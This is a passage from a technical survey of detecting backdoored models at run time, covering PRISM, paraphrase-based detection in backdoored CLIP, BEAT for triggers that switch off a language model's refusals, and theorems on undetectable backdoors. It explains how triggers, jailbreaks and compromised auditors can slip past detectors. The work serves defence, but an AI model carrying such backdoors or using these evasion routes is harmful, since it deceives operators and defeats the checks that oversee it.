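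A detector's AUROC can fall to chance even when the backdoor changes the detector's scores. In the last row of the invented table, the backdoor raises the scores of dog photographs, but those photographs happen to score low in a clean model, so the AUROC only reaches 0.50. An operator who has only the backdoored model can't measure this increase without knowing how a clean model responds to the same photographs.

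## Does a reference outside the model restore separation?

A defender rarely has a clean copy of the suspect model but may have another reference, such as an unrelated model that recognises the same objects or a request that any safe model refuses. She can then check whether an output is wrong for its input, instead of whether the input looks odd.

With a reference outside the model, the form of the trigger matters much less. Suppose a classifier has a backdoor that makes it label any photograph of a dog "cat". The photograph is ordinary, so a search for anomalies may find nothing. But the label is wrong, and a competent second classifier would give a different one, just as it would if the trigger were a white square.

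Ordinary mistakes also produce wrong outputs, however. If a classifier is 90 per cent accurate, it gives a tenth of benign inputs a wrong label, and a check on labels can't distinguish these inputs from triggered ones. As with mislabelled test data, even a perfect check would have an AUROC of only 0.95. Most operators would still want to know about the mistakes, but an alarm would no longer be good evidence of an attack.

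### A second model that checks the label

*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, a method that sends each image to the suspect classifier and to an independent auditor, usually CLIP. The defender needs no labelled clean samples and no access to the classifier's weights.

CLIP turns the image into an embedding $z$. PRISM compares $z$ with two references for each class $k$. One is the embedding $t_k$ of a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". The other is a prototype $c_k$, the average embedding of the images that PRISM has so far accepted as members of the class. The class score averages the two cosine similarities:

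$$S_k = \tfrac12\cos(z, c_k) + \tfrac12\cos(z, t_k)$$

If the suspect classifier gives the label $\hat y$, the support for that label is

$$\Delta = \exp\Big(S_{\hat y} - \max_{i\neq \hat y} S_i\Big)$$

A value below 1 means that another label has a higher score. Suppose the classifier labels a truck with a white square as "bird", and the scores are 0.18 for "bird" and 0.28 for "truck". Then $\Delta = e^{-0.10} = 0.90$. For a real bird with a score of 0.27 and a runner-up at 0.21, $\Delta = e^{0.06} = 1.06$.

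PRISM keeps a separate threshold for each class, because some classes are harder for CLIP than others. With the default settings, it is

$$\tau_k = \mu_k + \Big(-2 + \frac{\gamma_k}{2}\Big)\sigma_k$$

where $\mu_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are the mean, standard deviation and skewness of $\Delta$ for that class. The skewness term adjusts for a distribution with one tail longer than the other. If "bird" has a mean of 1.05, a standard deviation of 0.04 and no skewness, the threshold is 0.97, so PRISM accepts the real bird and rejects the truck. After a short warm-up period, it updates its averages only from accepted images.

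When PRISM rejects a label, it substitutes the auditor's. This helps when the trigger is ordinary content, because a customer who sends a photograph of a dog still gets an answer. A false alarm does no harm as long as the auditor's label is also correct.

### Hard triggers and weak auditors

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on 17 datasets and against 11 attacks. With CLIP as the auditor, they ran all 11 attacks on five datasets and three attacks on the other 12, or 91 of the 187 possible combinations. They report true and false positive rates for those five datasets, but no AUROC.

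The last column of the table shows results for GCB, the attack that was hardest to stop on CIFAR-10, and the other columns show averages over the 11 attacks. The same team developed GCB in earlier work.

| Dataset | CLIP's own accuracy | Change in accuracy with PRISM | ASR with PRISM | True positive rate | False positive rate | False positive rate with GCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | +1.2 points | 0.8% | 99.5% | 5.8% | 19.6% |
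| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | +2.0 points | 0.3% | 99.1% | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.8% | +3.3 points | 0.5% | 98.0% | 13.8% | 39.3% |
| MNIST (digits) | 43.6% | −1.2 points | 4.4% | 88.7% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 25.1% | −4.5 points | 3.6% | 96.3% | 6.8% | 13.2% |

The low true positive rate for MNIST comes mostly from one attack, listed at 10 per cent. That attack's success rate is listed as zero, so the 10 is probably a misprint for 100.

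GCB is a "clean-image" attack, a type whose trigger Xu and colleagues describe as a natural feature of the image. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time against seven of the eight existing defences they tried, including SCALE-UP and TeCo. PRISM reduced its success rate to 4.4 per cent. This is good evidence that an outside reference can separate inputs that perturbation tests can't. But clean-image attacks don't always defeat perturbation tests, since SCALE-UP reduced the success rate of the other clean-image attack, FLIP, to 0.1 per cent.

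PRISM reports only attack success rates of 0, 1.1, 2.2 or 4.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, which fits about 90 triggered images per attack. If so, GCB succeeded on four of 90 images, and its true success rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

The false alarms are a bigger concern. Against GCB, the true and false positive rates put PRISM's AUROC between 0.80 and 0.998 on CIFAR-10, but only between 0.59 and 0.99 on Tiny-ImageNet. If benign values followed a bell curve, a threshold two standard deviations below the mean would reject about 2 per cent of benign images, but PRISM rejected more than that on every dataset. This may be because PRISM learns only from accepted images, which leaves out the lowest benign values. Their absence raises the mean and shrinks the standard deviation, and both changes raise the threshold.

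False alarms also depend surprisingly heavily on the attack, even though Xu and colleagues count them only among benign images that the suspect model labels correctly, and the similarity CLIP computes between an image and the correct phrase doesn't depend on the backdoor. The variation probably comes from the running averages, which PRISM builds from the suspect model's labels, and that would make the auditor less independent of that model than it seems.

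Those averages also allow a weak auditor to work. CLIP alone classified 13.4 per cent of house-number photographs correctly, barely better than guessing among ten digits. PRISM still held three attacks to success rates below 2 per cent, with an accuracy loss of less than 2 points. Even if CLIP classifies digits poorly, a triggered image the classifier labels "3" can differ from the 3s PRISM has already accepted. On traffic signs, removing the running updates raised the average attack success rate from 3.4 to 23.7 per cent.

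A weak auditor can still reduce accuracy through its substitutions. On microscope images of tissue, where CLIP was 53.7 per cent accurate, PRISM kept the attack success rate to 3.5 per cent but lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 87.9 per cent.

The check also does not flag an input when the attacker's label fits the picture. Xu and colleagues exclude triggers that add the features of a dog to make a model answer "dog", because they don't regard the result as a backdoor. When they blended images equally with content from the target class, even a clean model gave the target label for 33.6 per cent of them, and PRISM left the attack success rate at 26.7 per cent. The exclusion is reasonable, but ordinary photographs can raise the same difficulty. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, "cat" is a defensible label even if the backdoor produced it.

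The 11 attacks don't include the concept attack on CLIP-based classifiers, in which the trigger is an object in an unedited photograph. PRISM could plausibly succeed with such triggers, but it hasn't been tested on them directly.

### A caption and its paraphrases

*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where CLIP itself is backdoored. The method takes its features from the backdoored model, so no independent model checks the input. Its outside reference is the knowledge that several captions mean the same thing.

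CLIP labels a picture by finding the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's. A picture of a real bird that matches "a photo of a bird" should also lie close to a paraphrase or translation of that caption. Song and colleagues found that triggered images match the attacker's exact caption but lie further from captions with the same meaning, which they call "shallow malicious matching". For example, a picture of a truck with a white square as the trigger might match "a photo of a bird" very well but "a picture showing a bird" badly.

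The detector collects variants of the predicted caption and finds a low-dimensional space that approximately contains their embeddings. Within that space, it looks for a region that lies close to benign images and far from triggered ones. According to a summary on the website Papernotes, it then draws $n$ points $u_1, \dots, u_n$ from the region and scores an image with embedding $z$ by its average distance from them:

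$$s(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z - u_i\rVert_2$$

The same summary gives an average AUROC of 0.922 on ImageNet over seven attacks, compared with 0.577 for SCALE-UP and 0.456 for STRIP. Checking the picture against only one kind of variant gave much lower AUROCs, 0.686 for paraphrases and 0.589 for translations. The results also depended heavily on the choice of region. Against the warped trigger, moving the region away from the original caption gave an AUROC of 0.931, while moving it the other way gave 0.246. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the others in this section.

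In principle, the test should also work when the trigger is ordinary content. If a backdoor links dogs to one caption about cats, a photograph of a dog will probably not match other descriptions of cats. However, the seven attacks in the summary mostly use artificial patterns, and the test works only if the backdoor taught CLIP to link the trigger to particular words rather than to their meaning.

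### A request that the model should refuse

A label is easy to check because only one or a few are right, but a language model can give many acceptable replies, so a defender needs to ask a narrower question. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask whether an input makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. They study backdoors whose payload is this loss of refusal, and their detector, BEAT, needs only the model's text replies.

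BEAT starts with a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as a request for a program that breaks into a government database. It samples ten replies to the probe alone, keeping only the first ten words of each, because a refusal usually comes at the start. It then joins the user's input to the probe and samples ten more replies. If the input contains the trigger, the model may start to comply with the probe.

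The score measures how far the two sets of replies differ in meaning. Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$ be the replies to the probe alone and $Y'_1, \dots, Y'_K$ the replies to the probe with the input. BEAT uses the earth mover's distance, which for two sets of equal size is the average distance under the best possible pairing $\pi$:

$$D = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(Y_i, Y'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance between the embeddings of two replies. Suppose all ten original replies are nearly identical refusals. If seven of the new replies comply, each at a distance of 0.8 from a refusal, then $D$ = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An input that changes none of the ten refusals has a score near zero.

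The probe has to be harmful because a model would answer a harmless question whether or not the trigger had switched off its refusals, so its replies would hardly change. The model also has to refuse the probe consistently, or the refusal rate has little room to drop. BEAT therefore tries ten candidate probes and chooses the one whose replies vary least.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on 28 combinations of model, trigger and prompt collection, with 100 triggered prompts in each. AUROC ranged from 0.984 to 1.000, and BEAT caught every triggered prompt at a 5 per cent false positive rate. One of the models was GPT-3.5-turbo, which outsiders can use only through an API.

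The triggered prompts were harmful requests and the benign ones were ordinary conversation, so the difference in content could have helped the detector tell them apart. In a separate comparison on one model, harmful prompts without the trigger barely changed the model's response to the probe, while similar prompts with the trigger changed it a lot. This makes it less likely that the difference in content helped. Many other tests lack such matched prompts without the trigger.

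Most of the triggers were inserted words or phrases. When the trigger was a sentence structure, AUROC fell to 0.937, probably because joining two texts can disturb the structure. Averaging over three probes raised it to 0.965, while the best of the three older methods reached 0.758. Joining should disturb a topic less than a sentence structure, but Yi and colleagues don't report testing a topic trigger.

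BEAT also detected common jailbreaks with an average AUROC above 0.96. These prompts get past a model's refusals without any planted backdoor, so an alarm shows that an input weakens refusals but not whether a backdoor is the cause. An operator would want to stop the input in either case.

### Does the defender have to know the harm?

BEAT works because its designers decided in advance which harm to look for. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attack objective, which is roughly the payload, in advance. They define a good backdoor as one that preserves the model's abilities and reasonable behaviour, since a model without these would fail an ordinary audit.

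They give two reasons. First, a language model already contains a huge number of harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a prompt makes the model answer in Spanish. A defender who looks for any such rule will raise many false alarms. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so the defender can't find it without knowing what to look for.

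Hughes and colleagues have in mind an auditor who examines a finished model and tries to recover the trigger. Their second reason is much weaker at run time, when the detector only has to work once a triggered input has arrived. Their first reason still applies, because the Spanish prefix changes the output abruptly and predictably, and only a judgement about harm distinguishes it from a malicious trigger.

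The defender doesn't need to know the exact payload, since a broad category of harm was enough for three detection methods. PRISM assumes that the payload is a wrong label, whichever label that is, and BEAT assumes that the model stops refusing, whatever the attacker asks for. Anthropic's linear probes for sleeper agents needed only a general question about danger.

Auditing is also hard when the objective is known. Hughes and colleagues measured the strength of the internal direction associated with refusal, but it differed too little between clean and backdoored models to be useful. Two methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients found other phrases that suppressed refusals, but never the planted one. A third method, which also used the curvature of the model's response, recovered the planted phrase 42 per cent of the time. BEAT avoids this search because the attacker's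 input supplies the trigger.

The assistant that answers correctly and then adds an advertisement is a harder test of the argument. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a dog and asks its breed and where to buy food for it. The model names the right breed, gives sensible advice and ends with a slogan. Checking the label reveals no error, and BEAT detects no change unless the backdoor also weakens refusals.

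Xu and colleagues extended PRISM to captions by measuring how similar a caption is to the picture it describes. Similarity averaged 0.306 for clean captions and 0.010 for backdoored ones. But the trigger in that test was a patch, and the payload replaced the whole caption with a fixed one. A correct description followed by a slogan would presumably be much more similar to the picture.

A defender who anticipates advertising can look for it in the replies without knowing that dogs are the trigger. Detection is still difficult because the backdoor activates when users ask for recommendations, and ordinary recommendations also contain brand names. Comparing the replies with a second model's would help less than comparing labels does, since two models without backdoors may recommend different shops.

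Repetition might be a better sign. If 50 of 1,000 replies to different customers end with the same sentence, someone should investigate, but by then about 50 customers have seen the advertisement. The known-harm argument largely holds for this payload, because general checks for errors and lost refusals miss it, and a specific check exists only if someone has thought of the harm.

A defender who can't name the harm could instead compare the whole model with others she trusts, as in the mystery-shopping method of Berta and colleagues. They usually train 14 clean and 14 poisoned models and evaluate the method by Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, J was 0.86, which corresponds to two errors among the 28 models. It reached 1.00 when they trained the models to resist small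 deliberate changes to their inputs. SCALE-UP, adapted to classify whole models, never exceeded 0.50 in the same comparisons. However, because the mystery-shopping method classifies models rather than inputs, it can justify rejecting a supplier but can't justify rejecting an individual input.

### Cost, delay and trust in the auditor

Checking each input against an outside reference can take time. PRISM with CLIP took 12.5 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, and the two models can run at the same time. BEAT took 0.88 seconds per prompt, even though it can store and reuse the replies to the probe alone. That delay might be acceptable in a chat service, but not in a robot that has to react to each camera image. The mystery-shopping method adds no delay once the model is in use, but the defender has to train 28 models first.

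An attacker can also exploit the auditor's errors. When Xu and colleagues wrote the name of the target class on the images, CLIP alone predicted that class 60.1 per cent of the time. PRISM did better, but the attack success rate against it still rose from 1.3 to 15.6 per cent.

A backdoor in the auditor is more serious, but it matters only if it matches the one in the suspect model. Xu and colleagues planted backdoors in both models and measured the attack success rate under PRISM on CIFAR-10.

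| Backdoor in the auditor | ASR with PRISM |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Different trigger | 0.8% |
| Same trigger, different target label | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, same target label | 100% |

They argue that the last case is unlikely, because an attacker would have to compromise two separately distributed models in a coordinated way. That is convincing when the models are separate, but less so if the supplier built the suspect model from the same public model that the defender uses as an auditor, because a single backdoor in that public model could affect both. A defender should therefore check where the two models came from.

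Independent references are harder to find in specialised fields, because few models cover them. Xu and colleagues tried QuiltNet, a model trained on medical pictures, as the auditor for the tissue images, after giving it the same backdoor as the classifier. Accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent, but the attack succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time. They then used CLIP to check QuiltNet, and the corrected QuiltNet to check the classifier. This reduced the attack success rate to 4.5 per cent, and accuracy was 95.8 per cent. CLIP performed too poorly on tissue images to be a good auditor on its own, but it did not have the backdoor, and the chain needs at least one model without it.

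## What do theorems say about the limits of run-time detection?

A theorem can cover every detector at once, as the total variation bound does, whereas an experiment can only show that the detectors tested miss a particular backdoor. A theorem's conclusion depends on what the attacker may choose, what the defender may see, and whether the defender checks the model before using it or checks each input as it arrives. This last distinction matters because a backdoor that nobody can find in the model may become detectable once someone uses it.

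In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when a defender who has the whole model can tell a trigger from an ordinary input. Whether the defender can do so depends on how many of the model's answers the attacker changes and how flexible the family of possible models is.

### The game

The game uses functions that label every input 0 or 1. All of them belong to a family $\mathcal{F}$ that both players know.

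1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{D}$, and an original function $f$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, which must change the trigger's label but may change the labels of at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

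4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a fresh random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger. She has to say which.

The defender can read the function she receives and see how it labels other random inputs, but she never sees the other function. The attacker knows her method. Her confidence is the probability that she wins against the best attacker, which is 50 per cent if she guesses.

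The trigger has to be chosen at random, after the attacker has fixed the original function. Christiano and colleagues explain that without this rule, defence can become impossible even for very simple families of functions.

### Two families of models

Suppose there are 1,000 possible photographs, all equally likely, and every model in the family labels exactly one of them "bird". The original model gives that label to photograph 17, and photograph 602 is chosen at random as the trigger. To change the label of photograph 602, the attacker has to use the model that labels only that photograph "bird". The two models disagree on photographs 17 and 602, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.002.

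The defender can flag a photograph if the model labels it "bird". She raises a false alarm one time in 1,000 with the original model. With the backdoored model, she misses the trigger only if the randomly picked photograph is photograph 17, which also happens one time in 1,000. She therefore wins 99.9 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the attacker could see the trigger before choosing either model. The original could be the model that labels photograph 602 "bird", and the backdoored one could give that label to another random photograph. In both cases, the defender would see a random photograph and a model that gives the label "bird" to a different random photograph, so she could only guess. Christiano and colleagues use this family to show why the order of moves matters.

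Defence can also fail under the normal rules if the family is flexible enough. Suppose the family contains every possible way to label the 1,000 photographs. The attacker chooses the original labels by tossing a coin for each photograph, then reverses only the trigger's label. The altered labels look as random as the original ones, so the defender wins only half the time.

### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of functions is. A family shatters a set of inputs if its functions can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The family whose functions each label only one photograph "bird" has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can label two photographs "bird". The family with every possible labelling shatters the full set of 1,000 photographs, so its VC dimension is 1,000.

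Let $d$ be the VC dimension. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the theorem puts her best confidence between

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-15d\varepsilon\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

For a family with $d = 1{,}000$, this gives:

| Largest share of labels the attacker may change | Best confidence is at least | Best confidence is at most |
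|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

Detection is therefore reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender reaches the lower figure by predicting what the label of the input being tested should be. She takes a random sample of inputs with the suspect function's labels and uses a learning algorithm to make the prediction. She repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function.

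Each sample contains about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, so it has at most a one-in-five chance of including a label the attacker changed. If the attacker may change one label in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. In effect, the defender uses the suspect model's outputs to build the clean reference she lacks.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that randomly picks one function close to the suspect function and compares the two functions' labels. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, but they consider it more promising for real backdoors because a defender could approximate it by randomly varying a network's weights.

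### Why identical inputs can still be distinguishable

Triggers and benign inputs come from the same distribution in this game, so the total variation distance between them is 0. This does not by itself rule out detection, because the bound applies to a fixed model and the triggers for that model.

Once the attacker has chosen $f^*$, its trigger must be one of the inputs on which $f^*$ and $f$ disagree. This set contains every possible trigger for $f^*$ but at most a share $\varepsilon$ of benign inputs, so the total variation distance is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For example, photograph 602 looks ordinary on its own, but it stands out when paired with a model that labels only that photograph "bird".

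A large distance means that a good detector exists, but the defender has to find it without knowing $f$. In the family with every possible labelling, the distance is 0.999, yet she can't tell which label changed. She has the same problem when any of 1,000 concepts could be the trigger.

### Defenders with limited computing time

The learning algorithm behind the general theorem takes exponential time, but a practical defender needs a method that runs in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Christiano and colleagues prove that such a method exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the family from random examples and the attacker changes few enough labels.

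They also prove a negative result for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. No polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker, even if the attacker may change the circuit's output on only one input.

This result relies on two cryptographic assumptions. One is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can determine which of two equivalent programs it came from.

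The proof uses circuits whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, so the defender can't predict the original answer. With the key, she could easily detect the trigger, so extra information about how a supplier made a model could make detection possible. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but they consider it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense.

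### Counting the questions in a decision tree

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Christiano and colleagues show that if the inputs are strings of independent random bits, a defender can protect small trees just by counting the tests and flagging any input that takes too many.

A leaf reached after $k$ tests receives a share $2^{-k}$ of inputs. If the trigger reaches its leaf after $k$ tests in the original tree and $k^*$ in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on at least a share $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of inputs. An attacker who wants to change few labels therefore needs the trigger to take a long path in at least one tree. If the original tree is small, it has few leaves, so random inputs rarely take long paths through it, and the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

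If trees have at most 100 leaves, a defender who wants to win 95 per cent of the time can flag any input that takes 11 or more questions. Each leaf that deep receives at most 1 input in 2,048, so even 100 of them would cause false alarms on fewer than 5 per cent of inputs. If the attacker changes fewer than 1 label in 4 million, a backdoored input's paths through the original and backdoored trees together take at least 22 questions. The original tree usually needs no more than 10 of these, so the backdoored tree needs at least 12 and the defender flags the input.

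This check uses how the tree reached its answer, much as activation detectors use a network's internal state. But looking at each part separately can fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simpler formula on only one input, or about one in a million if inputs have 20 bits. On random inputs, every gate still receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event.

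### Backdoors that nobody can find in the model

Run-time detection is more important because defenders cannot always find backdoors before using a model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, for a defender who can examine the model but has no triggered input. They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

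Assuming one-way functions exist, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier if the defender can only send the model inputs and see its answers. If the defender also has the weights, the proofs cover only certain networks with one hidden layer and rely on stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these networks draw their weights from a known random distribution, unlike pretrained models.

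Neither result shows that a triggered input would go unnoticed. The backdoor that works for any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The model has to contain the public key, so a defender who found it in the weights could recognise a triggered input when it arrived, even though she couldn't create one.

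The backdoor construction for networks whose weights the defender can read makes the same secret change to every triggered input. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the undetectability guarantee covers a snapshot of the model but not a log of its activations over time, so repeated use might reveal the backdoor.

Undetectability in this sense also requires triggered inputs to be extremely rare in ordinary data. A model that adds a slogan to every answer about a dog fails this requirement if 5 per cent of users' photographs contain dogs, because anyone who compared its answers with those of a model without the backdoor would soon notice the slogan.

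*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthens the result for models by proving that some backdoors in deep networks can't be detected even with unlimited computing time. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, and the later layers not to magnify or shrink differences too much. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, that is 0.1, which would limit any model scanner to an AUROC of about 0.6. However, the payload is unusual in that it makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output.

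*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers how hard it is to decide whether a network contains a patch trigger, which is a patch that forces the target label on every image. This belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. A triggered input makes the task easier because the defender can see the patch in it. She still can't test every image, but she can paste the patch onto a sample of them.

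### One detector for every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues' *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* treats detection as a statistical test between two explanations of the same data, and its results cover both models and inputs. The paper assumes that the defender sees the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. She doesn't know the distribution of triggered data, except that its total variation distance from the clean distribution is at least $1-\beta$, for some small $\beta$.

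When detecting triggered inputs, a defender may face a clean model and a benign input, or a backdoored model and a triggered input. Let $r$ be the probability of the less likely of these two cases. If infinitely many inputs are possible, every detector has an error rate of at least $r$ against some backdoor. When each case has a probability of one half, the detector does no better than guessing against that backdoor.

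If the number of possible inputs, $|\mathcal{X}|$, is finite but large, an error rate of $\alpha < r$ against every backdoor requires at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln(r/\alpha)}$$

training examples. With $r = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, black-and-white images of handwritten digits would require about $10^{116}$ examples, and CIFAR-10 about $10^{3697}$.

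These numbers are less alarming than they look because they count every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like noise. The detector also has to handle every pair of distributions that meets the condition, however strange. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios, so their description of universal detection as "an exercise in futility" applies only to detectors that make no assumptions about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training data.

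The theorem also doesn't constrain a defender who already knows that her model has a backdoor, because $r$ is then 0. So it doesn't limit AUROCs from tests that use only backdoored models.

### Guarantees that need more information

*SpecGuard* gives a positive result for inputs. A small clean model proposes words, and the suspect model accepts or rejects each one. Let $a_c$ and $a_t$ be the probabilities that it accepts a word on clean and triggered prompts. Then

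$$a_c - a_t \;\ge\; \text{TV}(p_c,p_t) - 2\,\text{TV}(p_c,q)$$

where $p_c$ and $p_t$ are the suspect model's distributions over the next word on clean and triggered prompts, and $q$ is the small model's. If the trigger changes the suspect model's distribution by 0.8, and the two models normally differ by 0.3, the acceptance rate must fall by at least 0.2.

The proof uses the same $q$ for both prompts. That is reasonable if the trigger is a meaningless phrase, but removing a dog from a question also changes what a clean model would say. If the backdoor adds a slogan after a correct answer, the bound also gives little protection while the model is writing that answer.

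*RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of poisoned samples when the trigger changes the input by an amount within a certain range. The guarantee does not apply to a semantic trigger such as an unedited photograph of a dog, because there is no change to measure.

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) reverse two rules of the defendability game, so that the attacker chooses the input and nature chooses the distribution. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers to some sums. To compute 17 + 25 when $n = 100$, the defender picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 17 + 40 and 25 − 40. The answers are 57 and 85, which add up to 42 modulo 100. She never asks for 17 + 25, so an error planted in that sum doesn't affect her result.

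The theorems cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions or polynomials, but no such form is known for recognising a dog.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from benign ones. The proof doesn't show that such models are common.

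### Trained networks and ordinary content

The defendability theorem gives almost no guarantee for a large trained network, because the VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of parameters. If the VC dimension were a million, the lower bound would exceed 50 per cent only when the attacker changed fewer than one answer in 30 million. If the trigger is a dog and 5 per cent of photographs contain one, the lower bound is 50 per cent for every family, and some attacker can force the defender to guess once the VC dimension reaches 21.

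These are worst cases, in which the attacker also chooses the distribution of inputs and the original function. An attacker who backdoors a photo app can't choose what customers photograph, and ordinary training probably doesn't produce every function a network could represent. The theorem therefore shows that a guarantee of detection would need further assumptions, not that detection must fail for the dog.

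The positive results also assume that the trigger is chosen at random, so they don't cover a semantic trigger that an attacker picks deliberately. For example, an attacker can choose dogs because customers often photograph them, or because a known detector performs poorly on them.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which extends the work on undetectable models to modern networks, says that a formal proof for trained networks would probably need a mathematical description of how their weights are distributed, and that this remains an open problem. Berta and colleagues, who tested semantic backdoors directly, also offer no rigorous theory for their results.

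One recent theorem is more encouraging about triggers that are common concepts. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach the model the trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was designed to be hard to learn.

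A rule such as "the photograph contains a dog" is easy to learn, so an attacker couldn't keep it secret from a defender with enough examples. But Kaneko assumes that the defender has inputs marked as triggered or benign, which a trigger-agnostic defender lacks. He also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists.
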